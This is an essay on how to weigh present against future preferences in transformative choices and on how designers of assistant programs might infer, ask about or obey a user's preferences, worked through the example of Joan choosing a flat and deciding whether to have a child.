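Suppose Joan somehow knew exactly what having a child would be like. She would still have to decide which of her preferences to go by. Imagine that she values the two outcomes as follows, and that her preferences won't change if she remains childless:

| | Childless | With a child |
|---|---|---|
| Joan now | 6 | 4 |
| Joan as a parent | 2 | 9 |

Suppose a woman prefers to remain childless, but would be glad afterwards of whichever choice she made. Her having this preference now doesn't show that it should take priority over the preferences she would hold for decades as a parent. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether a rational decision in such a case should depend only on what the person prefers beforehand.

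Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves, with a weight for each. If we leave out the past and give Joan's present self a weight of *w*, the formula is:

value of an outcome = *w* × value to Joan now + (1 − *w*) × value to Joan later

Having a child is then worth 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*, and remaining childless is worth 6. So she should have a child if *w* is less than 0.6. The formula can also account for uncertainty. If there were only an even chance that parenthood would change her preferences, the average value to her later self would be 6.5, and she should have a child only if *w* were less than 0.2.

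According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that the formula treats Joan's later self like another person whose interests she must balance against her own, and that it assumes a 9 from a parent means the same as a 9 from Joan today. Another problem is that neither set of preferences determines *w*, so Joan could choose whatever weight gives the answer she already favours.

It also seems wrong to give every later self the same weight. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that it will destroy his ideals. He asks his wife to think of him as no longer existing if he loses them. Most people would sympathise with him, yet they might tell Joan that she would learn something by becoming a parent. On the value-based view, these different responses make sense if children are worth loving and the Russian's ideals are worth keeping.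 A follower of Hume can say only that the young man dislikes what he will become, while Joan doesn't mind what she will become. Paul's argument therefore gives some support to the idea that people need reasons for their ends, because present and future wants can conflict and it isn't obvious which should take priority.

### What Joan would want after ideal reflection

Joan might hope to settle the matter by asking what she would want if she knew everything relevant and had thought it through. On one view, a thing is valuable for a person, and so worth pursuing, because she would value it after ideal reflection. The view resembles full-information accounts of welfare, but it covers all of a person's aims, including those that concern other people.

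On this view, Joan can be mistaken in wanting something for its own sake, even if nothing is valuable independently of anyone's attitudes. Suppose she longs to be famous, but only because her sister once said she never would be. If she would stop caring about fame as soon as she noticed this, fame isn't worth pursuing for her.

Information is enough when someone has only made a mistake about the facts. Williams's man already wanted gin, so we only need to tell him what is in the glass. But Joan wants both solitude and a family, and she may learn more about each without learning which matters more. Reflection would have to add to her values or change them, and the result could depend on the order in which she hears the arguments.

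For example, suppose she is going to read two essays, one in praise of family life and one in praise of solitude. Let a positive number mean that she leans towards a family and a negative number that she leans towards solitude. She starts at 0. Each essay would move her by 4, but has only half its effect if she already leans the other way:

- family essay first: 0 + 4 − 2 = 2
- solitude essay first: 0 − 4 + 2 = −2

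In both cases she has read the same essays and has the same information, but she ends up with opposite preferences.

It would be a mistake for an ideal reader to give both essays their full effect and end at 0 if the first had taught her something that exposes a real weakness in the second. To tell whether the first essay taught her something or biased her, we seem to need a view about what is worth wanting, and ideal reflection was meant to supply that view.

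The same problem arises in telling insight from manipulation. After a month in a strict religious community, Joan might give up translating and say she had seen the truth, while her friends might say the community had brainwashed her. She could let her present opinions decide which ways of reflecting to trust, but she may have no settled opinions about this, or have bad ones. Someone who trusted only one preacher, for example, would never listen to the arguments against him. Or she could trust whatever way of reflecting she would approve of afterwards, but this test is too easy to pass, because converts usually approve of what converted them.

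Reflection can still help Joan despite these problems. Perhaps most orders would lead her to the same conclusion if she had long enough. Even if half led her to want a family and half to want solitude, but none to want a life of counting grass, she would have grounds for rejecting the life of counting grass. She would then have to choose between the other two herself, perhaps by the kind of commitment Chang describes. She can also begin with steps she would trust on almost any view, such as sleeping properly and spending a week with her friends' children.

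### Surviving counter-arguments

In *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, Cailloux and Meinard (2019) propose a test that depends on how the person being advised responds to arguments, and doesn't require anyone to imagine an ideal version of herself. They designed it this way because they wanted analysts who advise people on decisions to make recommendations that their clients would really endorse.

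In their terms, one argument trumps another if the person thinks that it makes the other ineffective. She may think so on some occasions and not on others, depending on her mood and what else she has heard. An argument is decisive if no other argument would ever trump it in her eyes. Cailloux and Meinard then define two kinds of claim:

- A claim is justifiable if at least one decisive argument supports it.
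- A claim is untenable if every argument for it is one that some decisive argument always trumps.

Suppose Joan argues that she should take the Mill Street flat because it was quiet when she visited. Her friend points out that she visited on a Sunday, when there is hardly any traffic, and she accepts that this defeats her argument. She goes back at eight on a Tuesday morning and finds the flat just as quiet. She can now argue that it is quiet both on Sundays and on working days, which her friend's objection doesn't affect. If no other objection would ever make her give up this new argument, the claim that she should take the flat is justifiable.

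If Joan reads the family essay first, she thinks its argument defeats the argument for solitude, and if she reads the solitude essay first, she thinks the reverse. So neither argument is decisive. If she has no better ones, wanting a family is neither justifiable nor untenable by this test, and the same is true of wanting solitude. Having no verdict is better than having one that depends on which essay she read first. Cailloux and Meinard prove that, under certain conditions, every claim is either justifiable or untenable, but one of those conditions excludes arguments that trump each other in a circle.

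Two incompatible claims can also both be justifiable. In one of the paper's examples, a person's only evidence about whether it will rain is a set of equally credible forecasts that disagree. Joan might similarly be able to defend taking either flat.

Nobody knows every argument that could be relevant, so in practice an analyst can only collect the arguments he can find and ask the client which objections she thinks succeed. A preference can also pass the test without a further reason behind it. Cailloux and Meinard count anything that people can use to support a claim as an argument, so "I want to live there" could be decisive if Joan would accept no objection to it. Because the test depends entirely on what the person herself accepts, Gibbard's coherent Caligula could pass it with a preference for torture.

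### Turning choices into a utility function

Designers face a similar question when they choose goals for an artificial agent, a computer system that acts on someone's behalf. They often use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and design the agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility. A utility function can represent a person's preferences if they are complete and transitive and meet a few other conditions.

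Few people could supply these numbers themselves, so designers try to work them out from people's choices. People sometimes choose an option they like less, because they are tired or careless. A common way to allow for this is the Boltzmann model, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write as:

P(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* E[*U*(*c*)])

Here P(*c*) is the probability that the person makes choice *c*, and E[*U*(*c*)] is the expected utility of that choice. The symbol "∝" means "is proportional to", and exp(*x*) is e^*x*, where e is about 2.718. *β* measures how reliably she chooses options with higher expected utility. If *β* is 0, she chooses at random, and as it increases, she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

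Suppose that the Mill Street flat has a utility of 3 for Joan and the Elm Street flat has a utility of 2. If *β* is 1, then:

P(Mill Street) = e³ / (e³ + e²) ≈ 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4) ≈ 0.73

If *β* were 3, the probability would be about 0.95.

Designers use the formula in reverse, to infer preferences from choices. If Joan chose flats like the one in Mill Street 73 times out of 100, *β* multiplied by the difference in utility must be about 1. But the difference could be 1 with a *β* of 1, or 2 with a *β* of ½. It could even be −1 with a *β* of −1, which would mean that Joan prefers Elm Street and tends to choose what she likes less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones like this. A designer therefore has to assume something about how rational Joan is to infer her preferences from her choices.

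Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A designer could then treat Joan's choice after a week's thought as better evidence than one she made in a hurry.

The Boltzmann model also implies that the ratio between the probabilities of two choices stays the same when other options are added. It therefore can't describe Ruth, who changed films when an extra option left her without an excuse. Developers apply similar models to people's judgements of which of two language model answers is better, and these judgements may also depend on what people feel able to defend.

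### The reasoning that rankings leave out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so they think even a perfectly inferred utility function would leave out something important. Saying that one flat is preferable to another only ranks them, while calling a flat healthy or beautiful also describes it. Philosophers call such concepts "thick" because they both describe and evaluate.

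Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options using several thick concepts. She then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, and finally acts on the resulting ranking, which may have gaps. In one example, a person must choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor think them equally good. An ordinary utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and if two numbers aren't equal, one must be larger.

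Knowing someone's reasons also helps with options she hasn't seen. Suppose another tenant takes the Mill Street flat, and an assistant program has to choose between flats in Bell Street and Cross Street for Joan. Knowing only that she ranked Mill Street above Elm Street would be little help. If the program also knew that she wanted Mill Street for its quiet, it could choose the quieter of the two flats.

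This is a good argument for modelling people's reasons, but it doesn't show that preferences need them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say a desire to avoid pain can be a reason, so a follower of Hume could accept most of their account. They also allow that people sometimes act from habit, and that a reason may justify someone's behaviour without having caused it. If so, knowing Joan's reasons won't always help to predict what she will like. If the smell of floor polish attracted her, but she later said it was the quiet, she might have no interest in a perfectly quiet flat that a program found for her.

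*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that rankings also don't distinguish a person's values from other influences on her. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or giving in to social pressure, and her ranking is the same either way. A ranking also doesn't show that a patient cares about her health in order to be there for her children. This could matter to a doctor considering a treatment that would prolong the patient's life but keep her in hospital.

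A designer could put some of this information into the ranking by describing the outcomes in more detail. For example, "a career chosen from ambition" and "a career chosen under pressure" could be separate outcomes. Edelman and colleagues reply that this would usually require too many outcomes to be practical. The designer would also have to decide which differences to include, as Broome argued about Maurice's holidays.

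Economists have tried to solve the problem by setting aside choices that people make because of addiction or without enough information. Edelman and colleagues object that preferences can't determine which choices to set aside. They propose replacing simple preference rankings with "thick models of value", which represent how a person's values support one another and distinguish those values from tastes, fads and addictions. A system with such a model might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not just a longer life. They say this work is still mostly theoretical.

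It is unclear how much Joan's preference for Mill Street would count in such a model. Edelman and colleagues want to recognise what most people would call values, such as love, responsibility and community, but her preference is probably only a taste. There are good reasons to stop an addiction from determining where someone lives, but a taste for one street is harmless, and if both flats are equally good for love and community, that taste may be all that distinguishes them. Separating tastes from values is useful only if designers still give tastes some weight.

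In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) question whether people mostly act by weighing reasons. They propose that people behave as if they were answering the question "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?" They compare this to a language model, which continues a text by predicting what comes next. On their theory, people's tastes come from experience and culture, so researchers don't have to specify them in advance.

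They distinguish explicit norms, such as laws, from implicit norms that people follow but struggle to put into words, such as how close to stand in a conversation. On their account, being rational means meeting the standards of justification in one's own community. These standards vary, so some academic disciplines prefer logical argument, for example, while others prefer narrative.

If this is right, a program that asks Joan for a reason may partly be testing whether she can give the kind of answer its designers expect. Someone who described her grandmother's house might do worse than someone who listed three features of the flat, even if both cared equally. But Leibo and colleagues defend their theory largely by arguing that it explains the same facts as rational-choice theories with fewer assumptions, which doesn't show that every community's standards are equally good. The landlord who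 turns away applicants with foreign surnames might convince his neighbours that he was justified, but the applicants would still have a legitimate complaint.

### People who explain themselves badly

A designer who wanted agents to respond to reasons might be tempted to ignore every preference that a person can't explain, though none of these papers proposes this. Suppose two people want the same flat and would be equally miserable without it. One is a lawyer, who gives the housing association's program a list of reasons. The other is still learning English and can say only that she likes the flat very much. If the program gives more weight to preferences with reasons, the lawyer will get the flat because she is better at explaining herself. She might even have made up some of her reasons, which the experiments on choice blindness suggest people can do without noticing.

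Even an articulate person sometimes lacks the words she needs because her society hasn't developed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Elizabeth Barnes's point that disabled people can easily see themselves as "brave inspirations" but have no equally familiar way to see themselves as thriving in unconventional bodies. If a disabled woman wants a particular flat because it suits the life she already enjoys, everyone might hear her explanation as an account of how she copes with misfortune.

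Groups can have the same difficulty. Edelman and colleagues point out that political pressure makes schools concentrate on standardised test scores, so debates about education focus on raising those scores, and the wish for creative or well-rounded citizens goes unstated. An agent that acted only on aims people had explained would make this worse, because it would pursue higher scores and ignore the unstated wish.

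Giving more weight to slow, careful choices can have a similar effect. A program that did this might undervalue judgements like those of the nurses, who could tell which infants were ill before they could explain how they knew. Joan's quick response to the stairwell might also be better evidence of what suits her than a choice she made after an hour of comparing cupboards.

An agent shouldn't act on every preference that people fail to explain, because some are compulsions or prejudices. But asking for an explanation is a poor way to identify these, as Norton's study of hiring suggests. It would be better to ask how acting on the preference would affect other people, and whether the person still has it when she knows the facts.

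### Three policies for an assistant

Suppose Joan asks an assistant program to find her a flat and sign the lease. She tells it that she wants the one in Mill Street and can't say why. Its designers could have made it obey her preference, ask for her reasons, or infer them from what she has chosen before. The best policy depends on the situation:

| Situation | Obey | Ask | Infer |
|---|---|---|---|
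| Both flats would suit her, and her preference is brute | She gets the flat she wants | She has no answer, or invents one | The program may find a pattern that means nothing |
| She wants quiet and doesn't know about the nightclub underneath | She gets a noisy flat | Her answer can reveal the mistake | Her past choices can reveal it, if they show that she wants quiet |
| Someone else takes the Mill Street flat | The program has almost nothing to go on | It can look for a substitute, if she can explain | It can look for a substitute, if her past choices are a good guide |
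| She explains herself badly | She loses nothing by it | She may not get what she wants | She loses nothing by it, if there are enough past choices |

Obeying Joan has the advantage of leaving the decision to her. But obedience is a poor policy when she has made a factual mistake, and it provides little guidance for the program when her first choice is no longer available.

Inference may seem to avoid the problems with asking, but it depends heavily on which explanations the program considers. Suppose that Joan has chosen four times between a quiet flat and one with stone stairs, and took the stone stairs three times. The program compares two explanations, that she cares about stairs and that she cares about quiet. To keep the earlier numbers, suppose that she chooses what she cares about with a probability of 0.73. The program can then calculate how much better the first explanation fits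 her choices:

(0.73³ × 0.27) / (0.27³ × 0.73) = (0.73 / 0.27)² ≈ 7.3

If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she cares about stairs is now 7.3 / 8.3, or about 88%. But this assumes that one of the two explanations is true. Perhaps the buildings with stone stairs also had lower rents, or neighbours who left her in peace. And even if the stairs attracted her, they may not have been her reason.

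Asking works better if Joan doesn't have to compose the reasons herself. In Cailloux and Meinard's method, the analyst supplies the arguments and the client only says whether one defeats another. The program could tell her about the nightclub and ask whether she still wants the flat. It could also show her a quiet flat with modern stairs and a noisy one with stone stairs, and ask which she prefers. Someone who can't explain her preferences can still answer these questions. She might wrongly accept a reason that the program suggests, but this matters less when the question is whether she would still take the flat rather than why she first liked it.

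For a decision like Joan's, a sensible policy would be for the program to obey her by default and ask only when her answer could change what it does. It should tell her about the nightclub before signing, because she may not know about it. It doesn't need to ask why she prefers one of two suitable flats. If Mill Street is no longer available, it can use her past choices to suggest others and let her reject them without giving a reason. It should be more demanding when someone else would be worse off, for instance if getting the flat meant breaking a promise to another tenant.

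These policies are less helpful for decisions that would change what Joan wants. If she asked the program whether to have a child, it could infer from her years of choosing quiet mornings that she would rather not, but this would give all the weight to her present preferences. If its designers had made it maximise her satisfaction in ten years, it might recommend whichever life would make her easy to satisfy. Her past choices don't show how much weight her future preferences should have, and asking for her reasons may only show that she hasn't decided. The program could tell her what other parents report and how similar their circumstances are to hers, but it should leave the decision to her.
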